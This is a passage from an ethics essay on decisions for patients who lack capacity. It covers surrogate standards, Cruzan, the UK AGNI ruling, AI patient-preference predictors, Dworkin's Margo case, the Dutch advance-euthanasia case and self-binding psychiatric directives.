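| Best interpretation of will and preferences | What S wants, on the best reading of everything known about her | Much the same as substituted judgement | An expression of her will, though perhaps only about the tube |

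Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for using the first two. A surrogate should follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. Otherwise, the surrogate should work out what the patient would have chosen from the patient's values and past decisions, and turn to best interests only if those give no guidance. S's husband and parents would argue about the film and the church, and would consider her welfare only if neither helped show what she would have chosen.

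In England and Wales, best interests is the standard from the start, but the decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes, her feelings, beliefs and values, and what her family can say about them. If S's remark was sincere, it may well decide the case. But it would have to outweigh the other considerations, and a judge who thought that her life still benefited her could find that it did not.

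The third standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that states should replace substitute decision-making with support for people to make their own decisions. It also said that if nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

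While S is unaware, this hardly differs from substituted judgement, because all the evidence comes from her past. If she recovers slightly, the committee's standard gives weight to her present will, whereas substituted judgement still concerns what she would have chosen had she been able to decide. Someone still has to interpret her present will. She may be pushing the tube away because it hurts her nose, and a tube into her stomach might end the protest without settling whether she wants to live.

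The third standard also lets in other people's values more than its supporters hope. If S's husband and parents each offer an interpretation of S, whoever picks the better one makes the decision. The standard does require them to argue about S, so a doctor who says only that tube feeding is pointless has not offered an interpretation.

### Supporting a decision or making it

Supported decision-making can mean simpler language, more time, or help from someone who knows how the person communicates. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, points out that people often confuse it with doing what the person wants. A surrogate who does what someone like Groll's Carl wants because it is good for him is still the one deciding. On Barclay's account, support means giving the person enough help to make up his mind and then treating his will as structurally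 decisive.

Many modern laws that sound like supported decision-making fail this test. Barclay cites a 2019 statute in Victoria, Australia, under which guardians must give effect to a person's will and preferences as far as practicable and appropriate, unless this would cause serious harm. Guardians decide what counts as appropriate and as serious harm, so they remain the decision-makers.

Advocates of support say that surrogates treat disabled people as inferior or childlike. Barclay replies that deciding for someone with severe or profound lifelong disabilities can sometimes express more respect. For example, a man who cannot understand what an infection is might turn away from the antibiotic syringe. If his carers call this his decision and let him die, they may seem to value his life less than anyone else's. Barclay also worries that when supporters claim to find a decision in a few gestures,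 they may imply that a person with a profound disability has no inner life beyond what supporters can read.

The man with the syringe is a strong case against abolishing surrogates, but a surrogate should still try to support the person in deciding before deciding for them. Some people fail a capacity test in a noisy ward and pass it at home with a sister who can understand them, and a surrogate who skips that support won't find out that they can decide for themselves.

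### The proof needed to end treatment

S's husband has a single remark to rely on. *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) is the leading American case on whether that is enough. Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in 1983 left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. A former housemate remembered her saying that she wouldn't want to live unless she could do so at least "halfway normally".

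Missouri's highest court refused, because the state required "clear and convincing evidence" of the patient's own wishes and the conversation was too general to provide it. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision five to four. It assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse artificial feeding, but held that a state may require strong proof of a patient's wishes before anyone exercises that right for her. States could still choose to accept weaker proof.

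The majority argued that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, new evidence or a medical advance may still allow them to correct the error, but if they wrongly stop, the patient dies. We can put this as a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would have refused treatment, and suppose that wrongly stopping is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing. Stopping is then the better choice only if:

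*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If the mistakes are equally bad, *p* only has to exceed 0.5. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, *p* has to exceed 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.9.

Justice Brennan's dissent in effect disputed the value of *k*. He argued that a patient who would have refused treatment also suffers irreversible harm when her body is kept going for years against her will and her family's last memories are of that. This seems right about some patients, and Cruzan may have been one. After the ruling, former co-workers came forward who remembered further conversations with her. A Missouri judge found the evidence now clear and convincing, and Cruzan died in December 1990, almost eight years after the crash.

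S's husband would probably lose under Missouri's standard, because her remark resembles the housemate's evidence and her parents have evidence on the other side. A strict standard screens out weak inferences, but it also favours patients who happened to discuss comas with people who remember what they said, and few people have such discussions at 26.

### When contentment counts as consent

Cruzan's wishes could have ended her treatment. In Britain, courts have recently had to decide what follows when someone without capacity seems happy with restrictions others have placed on her. Many people with dementia or learning disabilities live in places they aren't allowed to leave on their own. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone against arbitrary detention. If a person's care deprives her of liberty, the state must follow a legal procedure and give her a way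 to challenge the detention in court. Article 5 doesn't apply if her care merely restricts her movements.

In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" by which care deprived someone of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that this could be true even of comfortable care, since "a gilded cage is still a cage". Lawyers took the case to mean that a person who lacked the capacity to agree to such care could not validly consent to it, however contented she seemed.

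On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to confinement by expressing wishes and feelings that go beyond acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the court whether the minister had the power to do so, and it held that he did. Lawyers call the ruling *AGNI*.

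The UK Supreme Court reasoned that the European Court of Human Rights had never used an acid test. The European court considers a person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. In hard cases, it is useful to compare her situation with that of a prisoner in a cell. The justices therefore held that *Cheshire West* was wrong to disregard how normal the person's home is, why she is under restrictions, whether her condition would limit her anyway, and whether she objects.

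The Supreme Court also held that "valid consent" under Article 5 is different from legal capacity. A woman may be unable to weigh up two care homes but know whether she is happy in the one where she lives. If she has that basic awareness and can communicate it, her acceptance can count as consent. The justices thought it arbitrary to ignore everyone's views because some people find theirs hard to express. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) quotes their proviso that nobody should infer consent where there is "serious doubt" about someone's feelings.

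Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, describe how the justices applied this to two of the people in *Cheshire West*. MIG had a placement in a family home and was happy there. MEG lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers, had outbursts and was sometimes physically restrained. The justices thought both had validly consented. They found no sign that the drugs had stopped MEG from forming a view, though they accepted that compliance counts for less when sedation could be suppressing objections.

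The ruling is about when Article 5 applies. It does not let a contented patient consent to an operation she can't understand. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) tells care providers in England that the new definition doesn't apply to consent to care and treatment, and that they must still act in a person's best interests.

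### How contentment can remove a safeguard

The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had intervened in the case. According to Kelly and colleagues, they argued that where European judges had accepted consent from people without legal capacity, those people had lost that capacity generally, for example under guardianship, and nobody had found them unable to make the particular decision about their care. After losing, the charities warned in a joint response, Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*, that potentially hundreds of thousands of people could lose protection.

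To see why, suppose that staff at a locked care home report that a resident, Tom's age but with a severe learning disability, is content. Under *Cheshire West*, an independent assessor would still have had to visit, and the resident would have had access to an advocate, legal aid and a court. If his contentment now means that he is not deprived of his liberty, he loses these safeguards. The assessor was also the person most likely to discover that he was sedated, was afraid of the staff or had never lived anywhere else, and the staff who report his contentment may be the ones whose care needs checking.

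Hft (2026), a charity for people with learning disabilities, made the same objection and recalled Winterbourne View, a private hospital where undercover filming in 2011 exposed staff abusing patients.

A competent adult who consents gains control over what others do, but the resident's consent gives him very little. If he stops being content, he still can't walk out, although he may get his review back. His apparent wish to stay therefore relieves the authorities of a duty more than it lets him run his own life.

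The justices understood why the 2014 majority wanted vulnerable people to have regular independent reviews, but they did not think this justified stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". They were also concerned that assessments can intrude on people living happily at home. Their interpretation of Article 5 may be correct, but it leaves open who should now check that the resident is happy. Parliament could require a short independent visit without classifying his living arrangements as detention.

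The proviso about serious doubt protects people less than it appears to. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026) reports the case of an autistic 16-year-old with a severe learning disability, who lives behind locked doors with at least three staff watching him at all times. Judge Burrows would not have found valid consent, because BM trusted his carers but didn't understand the restrictions. The judge still ruled that BM was not deprived of his liberty, partly because BM regarded the placement as home and did not find it oppressive. Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes a similar ruling about 18-year-old twins who could not have given valid consent but did not appear to object.

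In both cases, the person's apparent acceptance of the care was not enough to establish consent, but it was still used as evidence that the care was not confinement. A judge can therefore refuse to infer consent and still remove the safeguard on much the same evidence.

Other early cases went the opposite way. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) discusses a woman in supported living who had told different people different things about where she wanted to live. The judge drew no inference from this and found that she was clearly deprived of her liberty. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) reports the case of BW, who objects as loudly and often as her condition allows. Another judge called her the very example of someone the state must protect. People who protest are therefore fairly safe under the new approach, but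 it may miss those who have given up protesting.

Judge Burrows warned of a related danger in an earlier case, described in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026). He said that comparing care with a prison cell could make a highly restrictive regime look acceptable because the windows have no bars and the staff use homely words. He still found no deprivation of liberty. In the first reported Northern Irish decision, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the judge said that without a clear rule "different judges can and will reach different decisions in very similar cases".

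It is too early to know how many people will lose their reviews. The charities are right about how the safeguard can disappear, but some protection remains. The judge in the twins' case relied on duties to review their care and provide advocates, and she made sure both twins had been referred for advocacy before she closed the case. Whether the loss is as large as the charities fear depends on how well these duties work when no court is overseeing a person's care.

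### Predicting what a patient would want

S can't even seem content, so those deciding for her have to rely on her past. Relatives are often wrong about patients' wishes, so some researchers would give them a preference predictor. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a version in 2014 that needs no AI. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical illnesses and record traits such as each person's age, sex and religion. If most young women like S said they would refuse tube feeding, the tool would predict that S would refuse it too.

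Funer and Hempeler list three ways Rid and Wendler considered using the prediction. Relatives and doctors could discuss it, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Under the first, S's parents would have one more thing to discuss, while under the third, they could set the prediction aside only by showing that their daughter's values were unusual.

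In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4. They would further train a large language model on the patient's emails, posts and medical records, or on answers she had given to questions about treatment. Relatives could then query this "digital psychological twin". It might predict that S would want feeding to continue even though most women like her would not.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report two encouraging results, neither from a finished P4. One came from a machine-learning prototype by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others, published in 2025, which predicted people's treatment preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about as well as relatives do or slightly better. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the P4.

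The other result comes from researchers who interviewed 1,052 people at length and built an AI simulation of each. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would far exceed what most relatives manage. It would, but the simulations matched a smaller share of answers than that, because the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well matches 68%.

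As with relatives, a score of 70% shows little knowledge of individuals if 70% of patients give the same answer. Earp and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as language models do. That seems likely, but the main objections would remain.

### Is a prediction the right kind of evidence?

Funer and Hempeler revive an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that writing an advance directive is itself a choice, as well as evidence of what the person would choose. As "an act of will", it has a moral weight that no inference about her preferences can have. Even a perfect prediction of what S would have decided would lack that weight, because S would not have made the decision.

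This is a convincing reason to put directives above predictions, and Earp and colleagues accept it. But it gives S's parents no advantage over a predictor, because their view isn't an act of S's will either. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes while they can as into predicting them. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success. They also like the suggestion that the P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct while she is still well, which would serve both aims.

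Another objection is that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of reason for deciding about S. Imagine that 900 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo climbed over the fence without paying. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, but few of us think a court should fine him on that basis alone. The philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John object to population-based predictors on similar grounds. Even if 90% of young women would refuse tube feeding, their reasons may have nothing to do with S.

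The comparison is imperfect because the court can let the spectator go, whereas S's doctors must either feed her or stop. If they know nothing about her, they have to guess, and a guess based on 1,000 people like her is better than one based on their own feelings. The objection is much stronger when there is personal evidence that the statistics would outweigh. It also matters under a standard like Missouri's, which requires proof of what the patient herself wanted, because a survey of other women can't provide that proof.

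The P4 overcomes this objection only if its predictions depend on S. Starke and Jox warned that a model trained on a few of her emails might instead reproduce the most common opinion in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that testing can solve. Relatives would need to know the test results, because an answer could sound like S even if the opinion in it did not come from her emails.

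Critics also say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If S's brother correctly reported that she would refuse feeding, we would listen to him even if he didn't know why. They add that a P4 could cite evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

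But the brother is reporting what S told him, and John wrote the email himself. In both cases the evidence is the patient's own words, and the family could read the email and judge it for themselves. A tool that finds such an email is very useful, provided someone checks that the email exists. But if there is no email, and the model infers John's view of strokes from what he wrote about football and his divorce, the family needs a reason to trust the model.

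### What the predictor should predict

Some patients would not want a predictor at all, or would not want one to read their messages. Earp and colleagues would respect this and ask people beforehand whenever possible. Many people seem willing to have a predictor used. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it.

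Critics also fear that relatives will find it hard to disagree with a machine's high-confidence prediction. The 2026 reply is that families could decline to use the machine and would remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues think a disagreement might help by making S's father consider whether he is describing her wishes or his own. That is possible, but he might also give in because he is exhausted and a percentage makes the prediction seem authoritative.

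Schwan had asked whether the P4 should predict what the patient would actually choose or what would best fit her values. In their reply, Earp and colleagues choose the second. They give the example of a patient who refused injections while she had capacity because she was terrified of needles. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from her now, because the fear was not one of her deeper commitments.

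That is humane, and it probably gives the right result for her, but it makes the tool harder to test. Researchers score predictors, as they do relatives, against people's own answers, so a P4 that correctly discounted the fear would score lower. If they stop scoring it that way, they need another way to establish her deeper values, and a developer who finds a refusal irrational can always say that the tool was right to discount it.

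The argument for predictors could also extend to competent patients. Supporters say that relatives' judgement is biased and that a more accurate tool should correct it. But patients are biased too. They panic, misjudge how they will feel and give in to their families. If a P4 captured a woman's values better than her frightened refusal did, a hospital might one day ask why it should follow the refusal just because she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues do not propose this, and their tool is for people who have lost capacity.

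Buchanan and Brock's point matters more here than it did for S, because the woman who refuses the needle has made a decision that a prediction could displace, whereas S has made none when her doctors consult a predictor. The woman's doctor may show her the prediction and offer a numbing cream or a sedative tablet, and she may well change her mind. If she still refuses, a more accurate prediction gives the doctor a better argument to put to her, but it doesn't give the doctor any more right to inject her.

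## When earlier instructions conflict with present wishes

S left no instructions, so the people around her had to guess. Other patients have written down what they want, but seem to want something else once an illness has changed them. Philosophers usually discuss this using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She leafed through detective novels in no particular order, loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and struck him as one of the happiest people he had known.

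In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, the theorist of autonomy) imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, when she was fully competent. It asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. In this scenario, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the document and let her die, however much she is enjoying herself.

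### Critical and experiential interests

Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. People have experiential interests in feeling pleasure and avoiding discomfort. They also have critical interests in what makes their lives genuinely better, such as achieving something, keeping up close relationships or living up to an ideal. Most people think that they could be wrong about their critical interests, and that they would be worse off if they were.

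Dworkin also held that nothing serves a person's critical interests unless she endorses it, so anyone who wants to serve those interests has to consult her convictions. Margo no longer has a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin would consult the convictions she had when she signed. Her novels and sandwiches serve only her experiential interests, which he ranked lower. He thought autonomy supported the same conclusion, because the right to autonomy protects people's capacity to live by their own convictions, and Margo has lost that capacity.

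Many people care how their lives end, including the part they won't understand. But critical interests can't always come first. Franklin-Hall points out that a tiny gain in these interests would not be worth intense and prolonged pain.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser accepts Dworkin's distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if Margo has only experiential interests left, her doctors should serve those. As Groll reports, Dresser would sometimes set a directive aside if the patient's present life offers a reasonable degree of "pleasures and satisfactions". She also doubts that people can make an informed decision about dementia before they have it, since they can't know how they will then feel about their lives.

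This objection is good if Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, but weaker if she expected to be happy and still did not want to live that way. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, note that many people who write euthanasia directives regard happily watching children's television as a nightmare. If such a person were later content in front of the television, that would not show that she had predicted wrongly.

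Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that patients must be able to assess their whole lives before their present outlook has authority. In a 1999 article, she argues that someone values a thing if she can give some account of why it is good and accepts that she might be mistaken. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this. Jaworska would treat them like anyone else whose values have changed, and would return to their earlier values only when they can no longer value anything. She later adopted a weaker requirement, that the person care about something in a sustained way.

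Whether this helps Margo depends on details that the usual account leaves out. She still has values if she would be ashamed of being rude to a visitor, but she may not if she only enjoys whatever is in front of her. Nobody has heard her say she wants antibiotics. Her doctors know she is happy and infer that she would want to go on living.

### Values that an illness has taken away

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about when to turn back to a person's earlier values, but both would follow either her past outlook or her present one. Franklin-Hall thinks this produces odd results. In his example, Ms. Bell always wanted her family to keep its heirlooms, but she now has dementia and delights in giving them to neighbours. On Jaworska's view, the heirlooms stop mattering to Ms. Bell's interests at 85, because she still cares about making people happy. If she can't care about anything by 88, they start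 to matter again. It is hard to see why her interest in them would disappear for three years and then return.

Franklin-Hall would consider each value separately. He asks whether the person is answerable for having given it up, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why. Don, who once meant to stay a bachelor, now has a wife and child and finds his old attitude alien. Because he can still see what appealed to him about it, he has revised his view, and the old one no longer counts. Mr. O'Connor used to be deeply religious and thought it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving treatment. Alzheimer's has eroded his capacity for complex reasoning, most of his beliefs have faded, and since his wife died he has said he is ready to die. If he can't understand his former faith, he hasn't rejected it; as Dennis McKerlie wrote of such a patient, "the disease changed her mind".

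Franklin-Hall calls the values that survive in this way "enduring interests", but he does not think every old value survives. Wendy Mitchell, who has written about living with early dementia, used to love the bustle of the city and now spends hours looking out of a window. If she valued the city for how it made her feel, and it no longer makes her feel that way, her old preference has lapsed. Other values depend less on feelings. A man may want his grandchildren to keep visiting even when they seem like strangers, or want to stay faithful to a wife he has forgotten.

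When an enduring interest conflicts with what a person with dementia cares about now, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before the illness. This earlier self watches her present self with sympathy and learns that she will soon be in the same position. We then ask what the earlier self would want. This gives some weight to both perspectives and lets the earlier self learn what dementia is actually like. But we cannot consult her, just as we cannot consult Railton's ideal adviser, and relatives may attribute their own views to her. If Margo's earlier self saw how contented she is now, she might revoke her instructions or be horrified that nobody had followed them.

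Franklin-Hall does not claim to settle such cases. He thinks questions of life and death distort the discussion, and he leaves aside the claim that people have sovereignty over their own lives. That claim matters a great deal for Margo. A competent patient's refusal is decisive, so her doctors may not weigh it against her good. If that authority extends into the future, Margo's doctors may not weigh her document against her good either, and her interests become irrelevant. It must extend some way, since a refusal made before anaesthetic still holds while the patient is unconscious. But that patient will soon wake up and can then change her mind about the next operation, whereas Margo can never reconsider.

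### Replies to Franklin-Hall's view

Jennifer Hawkins argues that something can't directly benefit a person unless she responds to it positively at the time, or would if she knew about it. On this view, keeping the heirlooms can't be good for Ms. Bell if she no longer cares about them. Franklin-Hall replies with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Franklin-Hall thinks the forgiveness was still good for Jay, because his irritation didn't reflect what he really thought.

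The step from Jay's case to dementia seems rather long, though Franklin-Hall calls it short. Jay still has his old attitude to his daughter during the fever, and would have shown it if he had recovered. Ms. Bell may have no such attitude left. Jay's story shows that a passing mood doesn't cancel a value, but we need Franklin-Hall's separate argument about answerability to show that a permanent loss doesn't either.

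Emily Walsh argues that living with dementia might change what someone cares about, as having a child does, so we can't put every change down to brain damage. Franklin-Hall agrees that new experience may be responsible for some changes, but thinks we can sometimes tell whether it is. If a devoted grandmother no longer recognises her grandchildren, it would be strange to conclude that she has reconsidered how much they matter.

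Carter, in *Still There*, goes further than Walsh and argues that people with advanced dementia can change their values authentically. Carter adapts Christman's test of alienation. Someone with advanced dementia probably can't apply it to herself, but her carers can watch how she responds in different circumstances and work out her settled disposition. Carter concludes that they have a duty to scrutinise her directive.

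We can't tell from her good spirits in the garden and at dinner how she would feel about her new values if she could reflect on them. Carter's method is still useful because it separates a lasting change from the effects of a bad night or a carer she dislikes.

The argument has also extended from medical treatment to feeding. Shelton and Geppert (2025), who have written about the limits of directives on food for patients with dementia, reject Paul Menzel's complaint that they missed the cases central to the debate between Dworkin and Dresser. Such cases can arise several times a day. Someone who once asked not to be spoon-fed may open her mouth for the spoon, and her carers have to decide whether she is hungry, enjoys the food or is only responding to a touch on the lip.

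### The Dutch coffee case

Dutch courts have ruled on a real counterpart to Margo's imaginary document. The Netherlands allows doctors to end a patient's life at her request under certain conditions, including that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. She can make the request in writing in advance, to apply when she can no longer express her will. Regional committees, known by their Dutch initials RTE, review every reported death.

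In 2012 a woman with Alzheimer's disease signed an advance request for euthanasia. Her mother had spent 12 years in a nursing home, and she was determined not to do the same. According to the RTE's *KEY POINTS*, the committee's report on her case, she wanted euthanasia when she was "still to some degree decisionally competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she revised that clause. She still rejected a nursing home, but now wanted euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe", and trusted that doctors would perform it at her request.

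Later that year she often said at home that she wanted to die, and soon she added, "But not now." When her family doctor explained euthanasia to her, she thought it was going too far. The doctor mentioned a nursing home, and she replied, "All right, maybe then." She moved into one early in 2016. Asscher and van de Vathorst report that she roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. But several times when the subject came up, she said it wasn't that bad yet.

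The nursing-home doctor observed the patient for long periods, spoke to her family and previous doctors, and consulted two independent doctors, who both agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal conditions. On 22 April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the 74-year-old patient's coffee without telling her, expecting her to refuse it. The doctor later injected a second dose. When she began to give the lethal drugs, the patient sat up. The family held the patient, and the doctor quickly gave the rest of the drugs.

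Past and present wishes are harder to separate in this case than in Margo's. The woman had asked for euthanasia but reserved the decision about when, and in the nursing home she both asked to die and said "not yet". When she wrote the clause, she seems to have assumed that she would still be able to ask when the time came. She never wrote down what she wanted if she lost that ability first.

### How the courts read her request

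*Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* counts five bodies that ruled on the case in four years. The review committee found against the doctor. It thought the 2015 clause could mean either that the woman would ask for euthanasia herself or that the document would replace her request. Because death is irreversible, it thought the doctor should have followed the more cautious reading. It also objected to the secret sedative. Even a patient who can't understand euthanasia may be able to decide that she doesn't want a needle in her arm, so the doctor should have stopped when she sat up.

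The medical disciplinary court agreed that the clause was ambiguous and gave the doctor a warning. Prosecutors took her to a criminal court, although they assumed she had acted with the best intentions (Public Prosecution Service, *Doctor in euthanasia case found guilty but no sanction imposed*, 2019). That court acquitted her in September 2019. It considered the clause together with the woman's conversations with her family and doctors, and found that they clearly showed she wanted euthanasia once she needed a nursing home. It saw no point in requiring a patient to confirm a request she could no longer understand.

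The procurator general then asked the Dutch Supreme Court to clarify the law, and it ruled in April 2020. According to the court's *Summary, conclusion* (2020), a doctor may act on a written euthanasia request from a patient with advanced dementia if it specifically covers that situation. The doctor must consider the patient's intentions as well as her wording. What she says or does later may still rule euthanasia out, if it shows that her condition isn't the one she had in mind. She must be suffering unbearably. There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one, and the doctor may give a sedative first if the patient might behave unpredictably.

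The Dutch Supreme Court found no error in the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision because that decision left no room for interpretation. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) notes that neither ruling changed anything for the people involved.

The Supreme Court was right that doctors should interpret directives, because most people write them without a lawyer. It is less certain that the lower court interpreted this one correctly. The woman clearly dreaded the nursing home, but she also reserved the decision for herself, and the court had to treat that reservation as a preference she would have given up. The committee had the better argument about the needle. The woman may have sat up by reflex, but a pause would have given the doctor a chance to find out.

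### Dutch practice since the ruling

The review committees revised their code in November 2020 (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Under the previous code, doctors were supposed to try to discuss with the patient whether she currently wished to die. Under the RTE's current *EuthanasieCode* (2026), doctors must still try to communicate meaningfully with her, including about the plan to perform euthanasia. But they need not ask a patient who can't express her will whether she wants to live or die, because that would defeat the purpose of writing a directive. If she can't follow a conversation about sedation, they may sedate her without discussing it with her first.

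The code also treats a patient's objections differently depending on when she makes them. If she said or did something against euthanasia while she could still express her will on the matter, the doctor can take it as withdrawing or changing her directive. Once she has lost that ability, she can't withdraw the directive, and her objections count only as evidence of her present condition. They can still prevent euthanasia if they are clear or consistent enough to show that she isn't in the situation she foresaw.

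This rule is sensible, but it would have been hard to apply to the woman in the nursing home. Her family doctor could say only that she had lost capacity some time in the year before her death, so it is unclear whether she could still change her directive when she first said "But not now".

Doctors very rarely act on these directives. They reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia in 2025, according to the RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*. Of these, 499 involved dementia, and in all but seven the patient still had capacity to make the request. There were six such exceptions the year before, and in a Staten-Generaal document, members of the Dutch parliament contrasted that figure with the large number of people who hold directives.

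Dutch law would not allow euthanasia for a contented patient like Margo, because she isn't suffering. Asscher and van de Vathorst think the law is morally mistaken. They argue that the person who wrote the directive could weigh a happy life with dementia against the end she wanted for her life, and that her present self can't. But directives are usually less certain than this argument assumes, since people often write them with a parent's dementia in mind, and their own may be different. Lawmakers also have to consider the doctors who would carry out the directive. More than 200 Dutch doctors signed a newspaper advertisement saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

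### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people write a directive because they expect to object to it later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, works similarly. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, her psychiatrist should admit her to hospital and treat her even if she refuses.

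A patient with bipolar disorder is in a much better position than Margo to give this instruction. She may have been manic four times already, and so know what she says when she is ill and what she thinks of it afterwards. If the treatment goes badly, she can change the directive once she has recovered. When she tells her psychiatrist that she has never felt better, she is only saying what she warned him she would say.

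Without a directive, her psychiatrist might have to wait until she is ill enough for the law to permit compulsory treatment, and by then she may have lost her job and savings. She can also use a directive to choose the hospital, rule out a drug that made her worse, and name a friend to look after her children.

The main danger is that a psychiatrist who expects a patient to refuse treatment may treat every refusal as a symptom. She might refuse because another patient attacked her on that ward last time, which would be a good reason whether or not she was ill. She may be losing sleep only because she has a new baby. She may also have signed the instructions to please her husband, or because she thought the staff would discharge her sooner. And if the treatment is frightening enough, she may avoid psychiatrists when she next needs one.

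It matters whether she still has capacity when she refuses. If she doesn't, following her directive is no more problematic than following other advance instructions, except that it may involve force. If she still has capacity, she is more like the sister who asked her brother in January to ignore any second thoughts about her holiday, and she can withdraw her consent. Franklin-Hall has also applied his idea of answerability to Ulysses contracts, and it helps with the cases in between. If the woman can explain why she wrote the directive and what has changed, she has probably changed her mind. If she remembers writing it but finds it hilarious that she could lose her savings, mania may have left her unable to appreciate her own reasons.

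Her psychiatrist may not be able to tell the difference in one conversation. She could agree in advance to a short stay while a second psychiatrist assesses her, and reserve longer treatment for when both agree that she has lost capacity. If her psychiatrist is wrong, she would then lose a day or two of freedom instead of several weeks.

### What the person has authorised

Margo's document, the bipolar woman's directive and Ms. Bell's attachment to her heirlooms all give others some reason to act against a present wish, but only the bipolar woman has agreed to let anyone do so.

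| Basis for acting | What others have to establish | What a present objection may show |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to being overridden | The signs she described have appeared, and she can no longer withdraw her consent | Little, if it is the objection she predicted; more, if she gives a new reason |
| A general instruction | She was competent when she gave it, and it covers what has happened | Her situation may not be the one she had in mind |
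| An inference about lasting values | She held the value, can no longer understand it, and it still applies to her life | Acting on the value may do her more harm than good |

The Dutch doctor had a general instruction but acted as though the patient had consented to being overridden. The clause did not authorise anyone to sedate her secretly or hold her down. If she had written, "I may resist, and I want you to continue," the doctor would have had a much stronger case, though many people would still object to using force.

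When relatives can only infer what the person used to value, they should look for a way to respect it that burdens the person little now. Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, a once dignified man who wanders around his care home half undressed and doesn't mind. His children can ask the staff to give him clothes that are easy to wear and to close his door when they wash him. If he fights to get the clothes off, his children have no instruction from him to weigh against his distress. Ms. Bell's daughter could take the heirlooms home and leave her mother a shelf of other things to give away.

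### Signs that a directive no longer applies

The clearest sign that earlier instructions no longer hold is that the person changed her mind while she was still able to. She may have told her doctor, or torn up her copy of the instructions without telling anyone else who had one. Relatives should consider what she said in the months before she lost capacity as well as what she signed.

A directive may also rest on a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Someone who refused all treatment if she developed dementia, because she expected constant fear, may be calm, or a new drug may control the symptom she dreaded most. Before setting her directive aside, her family should check whether she wrote anything about being calm. If she wrote that she would not want to live with dementia even if she seemed happy, her happiness doesn't show that the directive is out of date.

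Her behaviour counts for more when it is consistent. If she pushes every nurse away but takes the same tablets happily from her son, she is probably objecting to the nurses. If she refuses the tablets from everyone, at different times of day and after staff have treated any pain, her objection deserves more weight. Forgetting that she wrote the directive is not evidence either way, since she wrote it for a time when she might forget.

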